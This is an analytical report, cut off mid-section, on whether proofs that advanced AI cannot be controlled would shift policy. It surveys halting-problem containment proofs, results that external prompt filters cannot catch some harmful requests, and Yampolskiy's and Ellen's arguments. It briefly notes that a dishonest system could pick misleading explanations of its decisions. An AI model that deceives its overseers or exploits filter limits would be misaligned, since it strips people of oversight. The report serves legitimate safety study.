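# How Expert Consensus on Impossibility Results Affects Technology Policy and Voluntary Restraint

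## The claim that a proof would change what people do

An impossibility result is a proof that no one can meet a stated set of requirements all at once under stated assumptions. Mathematics, computer science and economics contain many such results, and governments, research funders and companies have occasionally had to decide how to respond to one. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence. Researchers have spent years on the control problem, keeping an AI system more capable than people within limits that people set, and on the closely related alignment problem, getting such a system to pursue what people want, but they have no general solution to either. Some people who suspect that no solution exists hope that science could establish this, and that funders, governments and developers would then change course.

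*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum much concerned with AI risk, argues that a proof would change what people do. It imagines that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had calculated that the first uncontrolled chain reaction would set fire to the air, and that everyone could see the calculation was right. Governments might then have locked up the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants, severely punished cheats and hurried to settle the Moon and Mars. That world would have been frightening, but humanity would have had a way to survive. In the post's worse scenario, the physicists wonder whether the air will ignite but never do the calculation, and the first test, Trinity, ends all life on 16 July 1945.

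The contributor fears that AI research is making the same omission, and proposes a $10 million prize, to be paid only if someone proves that alignment is impossible. The contributor predicts that if the proof is clear enough, the forces to regulate companies and influence states "will become dramatically greater".

In the comments, the contributor narrowed the claim, conceding that some aligned systems exist, since a working thermostat is one, and proposing to look for a proof that nobody can *guarantee* alignment at every level of intelligence. The contributor imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with this proof, and an adviser telling Xi Jinping that the Party would eventually cede its leadership to artificial agents. Returning to the thread about two years later, the contributor thought such a result would help but not solve the problem, because companies could no longer offer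 assurances and the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before anyone builds such systems would be harder to reach.

### The calculation behind the title

The physicists did do the calculation, and got the opposite result. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air. He raised the concern with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Light nuclei fuse when they collide at very high temperatures, and fusion releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb heated a patch of air until its nitrogen began to fuse, and the fusion produced energy faster than the patch lost it, the neighbouring air would heat up too and the reaction would spread.

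Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the answer in August 1946, in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They compared the rate at which nitrogen reactions would release energy with the rate at which radiation would remove it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they used the most dangerous assumptions they could defend, including a generous 17.7 million electronvolts for each reaction. Hot electrons radiate energy as they pass nuclei, and this energy escapes because air is transparent. The calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They wrote that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. A bigger fireball would not sustain the reaction either, because radiation crossing it would pick up still more energy from the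 hot electrons and carry that away too.

The word "likely" matters because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still saw a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. They found the size of the safety factor (the ratio of energy lost to energy gained) disquieting and called further work highly desirable. The project's official history described the impossibility less carefully, as "assured by science and common sense".

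LA-602 dates from a year after Trinity, so it cannot have settled the matter before the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations by Bethe and Teller gave the same result, and the test went ahead.

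So in this episode, scientists asked whether they could safely continue and heard that they could. It offers no evidence of what the United States would have done in the middle of a war if the answer had been no. The closest thing to evidence is a remark, quoted by Inside Science, that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The remark is striking, but it was not a government decision.

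### The argument in four steps

The post runs together several claims that need separate support. Written out, the four-step argument goes like this:

1. A result shows that people cannot control advanced AI. Anyone who wants to prove this needs definitions of "advanced AI" and "control" that are exact enough for mathematics and still close enough to real machines to matter. Several people in the thread pointed out that no agreed formal definitions exist, and one comment predicted that getting them right would be harder than raising the $10 million. The proofs that already exist in the neighbourhood, such as the containment proof (no procedure can decide in every case whether a superintelligent program would do harm), buy their rigour with idealised assumptions.

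2. Experts accept the result. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Whether its assumptions describe the systems that companies will actually build is a matter of judgement, and competent people can differ about that with the same proof in front of them.

3. Funders and governments act on it. Officials have to hear of the result, trust the people who explain it, and prefer the cost of acting to the cost of carrying on.

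4. Developers stop. They might do so because a law compels them, or out of voluntary restraint, which means holding back from a technology that one could lawfully pursue. Either way, one capable developer that carries on could be enough to spoil the outcome.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a person who gives each a 70 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent. Trying for a proof could still be worthwhile, since a result that moved some money and some votes would have had some effect. But even well-founded confidence in the mathematics justifies only partial confidence in the outcome.

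### Replies from the same thread

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about AI risk, supported the discussion but doubted the conclusion. He wrote that a proof would not change very much, because the case for caution does not depend on one. Nobody currently knows how to contain an AI system that has surpassed its makers, and until someone does, it hardly matters whether containment is impossible or merely unsolved. In the bomb analogy, people already have reason to think that an uncontained reaction would be fatal, yet they "throw more and more enriched uranium into a bucket". He thought the obstacle was that so many people do not realise, or do not admit, that the danger exists.

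Another participant answered that a proof would help in exactly this situation, because people dismiss the danger as speculation or science fiction, and a rigorous, peer-reviewed demonstration would be harder to dismiss. Von Wendt agreed that it would help, though less than one might hope, since any proof has to assume something, and a sceptic who finds superintelligence fanciful will find it just as fanciful when a theorem assumes it. He then rewrote the senate hearing so that the chief executive calmly replies that the assumptions do not fit his company's system, that his engineers make sure they don't, and that one of the assumptions is pure science fiction anyway.

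The post's author accepted the point, which is hard to answer. Narrow assumptions make a theorem easier to prove, but they also make it easier for people to say it doesn't apply to them. A participant who expected any proof to cover only one kind of architecture compared it to telling people not to build atom bombs while leaving them free to build hydrogen bombs.

Another objection accepts the proof but denies that it would stop anyone. It draws on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This rarely troubles programmers, because they can prove that many particular programs stop, including nearly all useful software. Likewise, a developer needs only one safe system, not a test that works on every conceivable system. To obstruct the developer, a theorem would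 have to show that nobody can prove any system safe, which is a much stronger claim. Even then, the objector added, the lack of a mathematical guarantee would hardly delay a developer who was 99.9 per cent certain of safety.

The same commenter pointed out that if campaigners persuaded the world that no one should launch an advanced system without mathematical proof of its safety, they would already have achieved most of their policy goal, whether or not such a proof could exist. The argument for the prize tends to overlook this. The policy depends mostly on the rule for what counts as safe enough, which an impossibility result cannot supply.

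One comment gave a historical example of people drawing different conclusions from the same proof. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under extremely demanding conditions, supply can equal demand in every market at once. The commenter recalled that some readers concluded that competitive equilibrium was useless as a guide to policy, while others took the theorem as good news about real markets.

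### Three kinds of claim

Part of the trouble is that "experts say it can't be done" covers statements of quite different sorts.

It is impossible to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel and Ferdinand Lindemann supplied the decisive steps in proving this in the nineteenth century. But this impossibility result applies only to exact constructions with those two tools, and the problem can be solved with another instrument or by accepting a very small error.

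An infeasibility judgement is an expert opinion, without a proof, that something cannot be made to work in practice. The wartime view that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere, for example, rested on good physics but also on reaction rates that nobody had measured. Such judgements can be extremely reliable, but new measurements can change them.

A finding of danger is expert agreement that a technology works but causes unacceptable harm. Asbestos, for example, insulates well and does not burn, but its fibres cause cancer in people who breathe them.

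The statement that people cannot control advanced AI could be any of the three, depending on who makes it and why. If it is a theorem, it includes no premise about harm. Somebody has to add that a system outside human control would do serious damage, and that claim is a finding of danger, which needs its own evidence. Von Wendt's complaint can be read as saying that the added claim is what should frighten people, and that they can examine it today.

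### Perpetual motion

Institutions sometimes act on an accepted impossibility, and perpetual motion is the simplest case. A perpetual motion machine would run forever without a source of energy, or deliver more energy than it takes in. Physicists rule it out from the conservation of energy, a law that rests on experiment, so the conclusion is about as close to an impossibility result as engineering gets.

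The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775. Its minute of 3 May mentions only squaring the circle, but the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle, as Jacob (2005) describes in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*. A valet of the duke of Orléans wrote the paper that provoked the vote. He had calculated π as 256/81, using his own rule that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the circle since 1686.

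The dates of the ban fit poorly with the claim that institutions act because of proof. The Academy's own memoirs show that geometers were convinced by 1701 that the circle could not be squared, and held back from a verdict only because they lacked an absolute demonstration. Lindemann's proof came more than a century after the ban. Johann Lambert had shown in 1768, seven years before the ban, that π is irrational, but this was only a first step, and hardly anyone noticed at the time. The Academy did cite partial results by Gregory and Newton when it explained the ban, but it also cited seventy years' experience that refuting circle-squarers never persuaded them, a popular rumour that governments would pay large rewards for a solution, and the ruin that the obsession had brought on families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the ruin, since about ten of some 150 circle-squarers behaved unreasonably.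 The academicians had thought the problem impossible for three quarters of a century, and they acted on that judgement when reading the submissions had become a nuisance.

Nor did the amateurs give up. Authors whom the Academy turned away took their solutions to the public instead, and one, Vausenville, sued.

Patent offices now do the same thing more formally. In Britain, under *Section 4* of the Intellectual Property Office's guidance to examiners, a machine that clearly contradicts well-established physical laws has no industrial application and so cannot be patented. If an invention rests on a theory that is merely doubtful, the examiner asks whether the applicant's evidence gives a reasonable prospect that the theory would turn out to be valid at a full trial with expert witnesses. Hearing officers have considered, among other things, how far scientists in the field accept the theory.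 Perpetual motion machines are refused without this test because there is "no substantial doubt" to resolve. The guidance is in effect a written default rule that sets what is permitted while experts disagree, and therefore which side has to produce the proof.

The United States Patent and Trademark Office shifts the burden more bluntly. It does not ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but its *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* makes an exception for perpetual motion. The office also rejects claims as inoperable if they contradict generally accepted science. *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability*, from an American legal text, gives the example of Newman v. Quigg, a case about an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* contain similar wording for international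 examiners.

Some perpetual motion machines still get past patent examiners. The American office granted a patent on 19 May 1959 for what Colorado Lawyer's *perpetual discussion* describes as a perpetual motion machine. Patentology (2015) recounts how Australia's office accepted an application for another. Until a later reform, Australian examiners had no duty to report on whether an invention was useful. Even when every physicist agrees that a machine is impossible, an official must be responsible for rejecting it on that ground.

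Neither the Academy nor the patent offices gave up anything they wanted by rejecting perpetual motion machines, and a machine that a patent examiner approved by mistake would not work. But an AI system that nobody can guarantee to control might work very well and find buyers.

### Four ways to respond

People who accept an impossibility result can respond in four ways, and the four-step argument works only if developers choose to *give up the goal*. The Academy did so when it stopped reviewing submissions from circle-squarers.

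People can also *drop a requirement*. Archimedes could not give π exactly, so he showed that it lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, and the Academy began its explanation of the ban by stressing how useful such approximations are. A developer could drop the word "guarantee", or promise control only for a limited period or set of uses.

Another option is to restrict the cases, as programmers do when they keep to programs that they can prove will stop. This is legitimate if someone shows that the system in question belongs to the easier class. The chief executive in von Wendt's hearing merely says that it does.

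Finally, people can *accept the remaining risk*, as the developer with 99.9 per cent certainty would, and as the physicists at Los Alamos did. The Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman objected. In March 1946, before the American navy's first underwater atomic test, he wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe looked, to an outsider, "exceedingly weak". The letter reached General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the test took place that July. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a calculation ruling out a self-spreading nuclear fire in the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

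## What has been proved about controlling advanced AI

Most attempts to prove that people cannot control advanced AI start from the halting problem. The later results reuse the central trick of Turing's 1936 proof.

### The halting problem

Suppose someone claims to have a procedure, H, that takes the text of any program and an input, and correctly reports in finite time whether the program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. A sceptic can use H to build a new program, Contrary. When Contrary receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops at once if H reports that it would run forever.

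The sceptic then gives Contrary its own text. If H reports that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever, and if H reports that Contrary runs forever, it stops. H is wrong either way, so no procedure can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no procedure can answer every case correctly.

The proof does not depend on a computer's speed or memory, so a faster computer would not help. Running a program and waiting is not enough either. This gives an answer if the program stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

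### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. For example, if the property is printing a certain warning, someone who wants to know whether a program T stops on an input I can write a combined program that runs T on I, discards the output, and then prints the warning. The combined program prints the warning exactly when T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program prints the warning could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

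Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, and doesn't limit checks on how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a procedure can do by counting them. Such checks are useful because a rule about a program's text can guarantee something about its behaviour. If a programming language only allows instructions to be repeated a fixed number of times, every program in that language stops, so a checker only has to confirm that a program is written in that language.

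### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They are generous to the safety engineer, who has already managed to state exactly what counts as harm and now needs only two procedures. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) uses Harm and blocks the run if the answer is "true" and allows it if the answer is "false". Control is easy to write once someone has Harm, so the proof is about Harm:

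1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I cannot hurt anyone, because T is sealed off from the outside world.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I and then, if that run ends, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input. Then someone can apply it to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input, and it will return "true" exactly when T stops on I.
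5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is correct, and it is Rice's argument with a harmful instruction in place of the warning. To connect it with superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex, and that it has at least one harmful instruction available. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

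Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless does not meet this definition, but it never lets a harmful program through. Such checkers exist, and the crudest simply blocks everything. The theorem shows that any checker of this kind must also block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. Those errors can all be false alarms.

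The proof also assumes that the machine lets the outcome of an arbitrary computation determine whether it does something harmful. Without this assumption, harm need not be undecidable. For example, a machine could run any program it is given, discard the result and print "done". Nobody could always predict whether "done" would appear, but the machine would harm no one. A capable AI system might well be designed in a way that meets the assumption, but the proof does not establish this.

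Alfonseca and colleagues also compare inspecting a superintelligence to finding busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (an idealised computer) that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, out of all the machines with the same number of internal states that eventually stop. When the paper was written, nobody had established which five-state machine was the busy beaver, and nobody had been able to prove that about 40 tiny machines run forever. The paper argued that a superintelligence, with its vast number of states, must be harder to judge. But an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. For any fixed number of states, there is a correct answer that people may be able to find. Undecidability means only that the methods must keep growing more complex as the number of states rises. The comparison is a good reason to expect verification of large systems to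 be very difficult, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible.

### The reply from Cambridge

The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, and many journalists took it to mean that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a correction, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that if the journalists were right, society would have to move resources away from formal verification (the mathematical checking of software) and AI safety, because both fields would be working on intractable problems. The proposer of the $10 million prize hopes a proof would have almost the opposite effect.

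The correction is that particular programs can be proved safe, even though no procedure can prove or refute the safety of every program. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. A person can prove it safe by listing everything it does, which takes one line. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers routinely reason about what specific software will do, and researchers have verified that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

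Examining one program at a time doesn't help if that program will run whatever people feed it. The containment proof uses such a program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input. CSER has a better answer, that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that executed programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation but has reasons for choosing which ones to do.

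Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something like this. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of program, such as train schedulers, but think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need too much freedom and too much information about the world to belong to such a class. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a system can be both checkable and extremely capable, a question Rice's theorem does not settle.

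In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that nobody can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment, but point out that developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved aligned. They would also require every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. They argue that alignment should come from the architecture, because trying to establish it in an existing model runs into Rice's theorem. Developers of today's large language models take the approach the paper argues against, training the models on data and then trying to find out what they do.

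### Newer theorems

One objection to all these proofs is that real computers are finite. If a system has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes, its safety is decidable, because someone could in principle test every input. The testing may still take too long to be practical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal (2026) on checking an alignment property over all of a system's possible inputs. Agarwal shows that this task is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through once from input to output. This means that, in the worst case, the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the task is undecidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that people may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted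 conditions, but denies that this amounts to a general guarantee.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* likewise concludes, using Rice's theorem, that no verifier can certify that a system able to carry out any computation will behave safely on every possible input. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and the paper concludes from this that an AI system could be safe even if nobody working within a given formal system could prove it. This is right as a general possibility, but it gives no reason to think that the system a developer wants to build will be one of these cases.

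Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title, under strict definitions of each. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, and *trusted* if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too. The proof allows the system to answer "don't know", which avoids one weakness of the containment proof.

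The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. G is a program that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot output "well-behaved", because G would then loop. So G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer. The human's proof depends on assuming that A is accurate. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because the same method produces a new program that defeats the retrained system.

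Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from halting to "harmful states", provided that A always finishes and does not enter such states itself. They also give a version with time limits, which partly covers finite machines. For any limit, they can construct a question that A cannot answer in much less than the whole time allowed, although a person has a short proof. Even if A only has to give probabilities that are right to within 0.25, rather than be perfectly accurate, there is still a program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent and on which A must abstain.

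But the system that abstains on G harms nobody by failing to match a person on a question designed to defeat it. Under these definitions, one such failure disqualifies it from human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say that this is a worst-case result and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study the filters that many developers put around a language model to catch dangerous requests before they reach it, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. They prove that there are models for which no efficient prompt filter can distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals. They also assume that certain cryptographic puzzles take a set amount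 of computation to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They prove a similar result for filters on answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model, in a setting where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

These theorems prove that unfilterable models exist, though Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct behave in a contrived way. They reply that in cryptography, contrived weaknesses often become real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. They conclude that external filters cannot provide safety and that judgement has to be part of the model itself, so their theorem is a reason to distrust filters and work on the model's own judgement.

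A theorem would support the first step of the four-step argument only if it covered every advanced system a developer might build, and none of these theorems does. The undecidability results rule out a universal checker by constructing one program that it gets wrong, and the filtering results construct one model that filters cannot handle. A developer may be able to avoid such cases, but one who trains a system without knowing how it works can hardly claim to have avoided them.

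### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that control is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving its own design, and agrees that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable because anyone can verify its code.

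He also argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, yet nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. His description of normal practice is only partly true. Computer scientists do check whether a problem is undecidable, but if it is, they often work on a restricted version, as researchers in program verification have done. As policy, his argument puts the burden of proof on the builder by default, much as the British patent guidance puts it on the applicant.

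But the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable does not prove that it is unsolvable, and Yampolskiy is inconsistent on this point. He writes that "we show that the AI Control Problem is not solvable", and soon afterwards that nobody knows the problem's status with any confidence. The later journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, contains both statements. He also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are friendly. A single counterexample would refute that claim. Yudkowsky distinguished between proving something impossible from stated axioms and saying "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that whenever he had called something impossible he had meant the latter, which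 this report calls an infeasibility judgement.

Yampolskiy's reasoning comes down to this:

1. To control an AI system, people must be able to explain its decisions, predict its actions and verify that it is safe.
2. With a system much more intelligent than they are, people cannot do any of these completely.
3. When human survival is at stake, incomplete control is not enough.
4. So people cannot control advanced AI.

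*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) marks as unproved the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, because the argument for it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof. The underlying point is still sound. Only the full record of a computation explains a decision perfectly, and several simpler explanations usually fit the same decision, so a dishonest system could choose the one that makes a bad decision look good. This is a reason not to rely on a system's explanations of itself, but it does not show that control requires perfect explanations. Company boards, for example, act on summaries of the financial accounts and hire auditors to check them.

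Yampolskiy claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a more intelligent system will do, even when they know its final goals. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, but can predict that it will win, and that it will do so by moving chess pieces. Control needs this coarser sort of prediction, about which outcomes a system will and will not bring about, and anyone who declares a system aligned needs some evidence for it. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough, and they note that the proof relies on an unstated definition of unaligned superhuman intelligence.

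The premise about verification has the strongest mathematical support, from Rice's theorem and a result in logic by Martin Löb. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider illustrates Löb's theorem with a system called Deep Thought 1.0, which must design a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To approve the successor in advance, it would need a blanket proof that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both reason within the same consistent formal system. Deep Thought 1.0 could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, and people outside the system could justify more by making stronger assumptions. Haider also cites a proof by Leeuwen and Wiedermann that, like Rice's theorem, concerns general methods. It shows that no such method can verify a robot's ethical and legal behaviour while the robot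 runs.

Yampolskiy's most direct argument against control uses a paradox. If a person gives an AI system the order "Disobey this order", the system disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no system can carry out every order. The survey limits this result to *explicit* control, in which a system takes instructions literally. A car under explicit control would respond to "Please stop the car!" by stopping at once, even on a motorway, while one under implicit control would use common sense and find a safe place first. The survey also considers aligned control, in which the system works out what the person really intends, and delegated control, in which it decides for itself what is best for the person, and leaves both open. It adds that the proof would apply equally to human beings, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. But a well-disciplined soldier can be controlled in the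 ordinary sense of the word, even though some orders contradict themselves, so the proof does not address what people mean by control.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety does not exist where existential risks are concerned. Haider accepts nearly the same list of limits but makes the opposite recommendation, that people should stop pursuing perfect control and spend the money on monitoring, human oversight and other ways of managing risk. No theorem can decide between them, because they disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, as Bridgman and Bethe did over the bomb.

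### Five kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy survey the varied results that people group together as proof that AI has limits. They sort these results into five classes by mechanism, each of which involves a mismatch between the size of a task and the means available for it.

*Deduction* covers limits on what people or machines can establish with certainty. It includes the halting problem, Rice's theorem and the containment proof, and most of the proofs use self-reference.

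Different causes can produce identical evidence, a problem called *indistinguishability*, and more of the same evidence cannot show which cause is the real one. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose. An AI system that uses people's behaviour to learn what they want faces the same ambiguity, and choosing the simplest explanation is provably not enough to resolve it.

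The "no free lunch" theorems concern *induction*, which means drawing general conclusions from limited experience. They show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. But real problems have structure, so some algorithms do much better than others in practice.

*Trade-offs* arise when several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the classic case, shows that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

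Finally, *intractability* covers tasks that are possible in principle but require too many resources. For example, a shallow neural network would need exponentially many parameters to imitate some deep ones.

More data can help with impossibility results based on induction, new kinds of evidence or further assumptions can help with those based on indistinguishability, and trade-offs require someone to choose between competing goals. The results based on deduction are the ones that support the claim that nobody can guarantee control, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that they rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. They also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

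### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen gives an argument that does not depend on computability, and he credits its technical reasoning to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. In *The Control Problem*, a post from June 2023, Ellen asks whether the problem of keeping self-sufficient learning machinery safe might be unsolvable, not just unsolved. By "self-sufficient" he means that the machinery maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help.

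*The convergent dynamic we missed* summarises the argument. A control system detects effects, compares them with a target and corrects them. Because its sensors and computing power are finite, it can do this for only a small part of the machinery's effects on its surroundings. Some of the effects it misses will happen to help the components that caused them last longer or multiply, so those components become more common without anyone intending it, just as useful traits spread among living things. Machinery needs different conditions from people. Chip factories use extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and electronics do well without oxygen or water. Over a long enough period, the planet therefore drifts towards conditions that suit machines and kill humans. Ellen and Landry call this substrate-needs convergence, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe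 from such a system is not to build it.

This argument is attractive partly because it would apply even to a system that started out with good values, and critics have attacked it on that point. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one commenter answered that a powerful aligned agent would make sure that conditions on Earth depended on its deliberate decisions rather than on selection. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability he denies such an agent would have, because aligning effects in the outside world requires the same limited feedback loops.

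Others have pointed to examples of lasting restraint, such as Hindus in India, who have refused to eat cattle for a very long time even though eating them would often have benefited them. Ellen finds such analogies unhelpful. He says that a few thousand years is brief in evolutionary terms, and that humans and cows need much the same environment, while humans and machines need different ones. Engineers can also add redundant safeguards, so that the system fails only if all of them fail together. Ellen accepts that this works in aircraft, where conditions are stable and people understand what needs protecting, but says it does not work in machinery that constantly changes what it does.

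The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a controller that cannot track most effects also cannot prevent the harmful ones. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without tracking individual molecules. Under the law of requisite variety, a theorem in cybernetics, a controller's complexity limits how far it can reduce variation in outcomes. To apply this theorem, Ellen and Landry would have to show that keeping the planet habitable takes more complexity than any machine could have, and they haven't. It seems easy to describe simplified worlds in which a controller succeeds, so their claim has to depend on facts about the real world.

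In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen appears to recognise that the work is unfinished. He describes a field of research that would establish limits on controlling any AGI by any means, identify a dangerous process that exceeds those limits, and derive a contradiction with long-term safety. A writer who summarised the argument with Ellen's help, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, became less sceptical while studying it but declined to say whether it was true. The argument is currently a judgement about what is infeasible over very long periods. It may deserve more attention than it has had, but there is not yet a proof that a government could ask mathematicians to check.

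### The results compared

| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's halting proof and Rice's theorem | Programs with no limit on time or memory; for Rice, a property of behaviour that only some programs have | A procedure that is right about every program | Proofs about particular programs; checks on a program's text; checkers that may abstain |
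| Alfonseca and colleagues | An exact definition of harm; a machine that can run any program and may do harm depending on the outcome | A checker that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one | Over-cautious checkers; machines that do not run arbitrary programs |
| Melo and colleagues | An arbitrary AI model and a non-trivial test of alignment | A general way to establish alignment after someone has made the model | Systems built from operations already proved aligned, if these can be capable enough |
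| Panigrahy and Sharan | No false claims at all, people who assume this, and a standard of matching humans on every provable problem | A system that meets all three conditions | Very capable systems that sometimes abstain; looser definitions |
| Ball and colleagues | Hard cryptographic puzzles; for prompts, a filter weaker than the model | Efficient outside filters that work for every model | Safety built into the model; filters that work for many actual models |
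| Yampolskiy | That control needs complete explanation, prediction and verification, and that partial safety is not enough | Guaranteed control of a self-improving superintelligence, if the premises hold | Control of simpler systems; control that is good enough without a guarantee |
| Ellen and Landry | Self-sufficient machinery, and harmful side effects that no controller can keep within limits | Long-term human survival alongside such machinery, if the premises hold | Whether the premises hold; AI systems that depend on people for their upkeep |

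## What counts as expert consensus, and whether there is one on AI control

No theorem yet covers every advanced AI system that a developer might build. Even if one did, the second step of the four-step argument would require experts to accept it. Strictly, expert consensus is wide agreement among people with relevant competence, based on evidence they have examined. In debates about AI, people use the phrase more loosely, for four different things.

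In a survey, many researchers answer the same questions separately, so the results include the views of doubtful and indifferent researchers as well as committed ones. But respondents can give an opinion about a proof without having read it.

An *assessment report* records what a panel can agree on after reading the research, as panels on the ozone layer have done since the 1980s. The panel has at least examined the evidence, but its members must all accept the wording, and vague wording can hide a disagreement.

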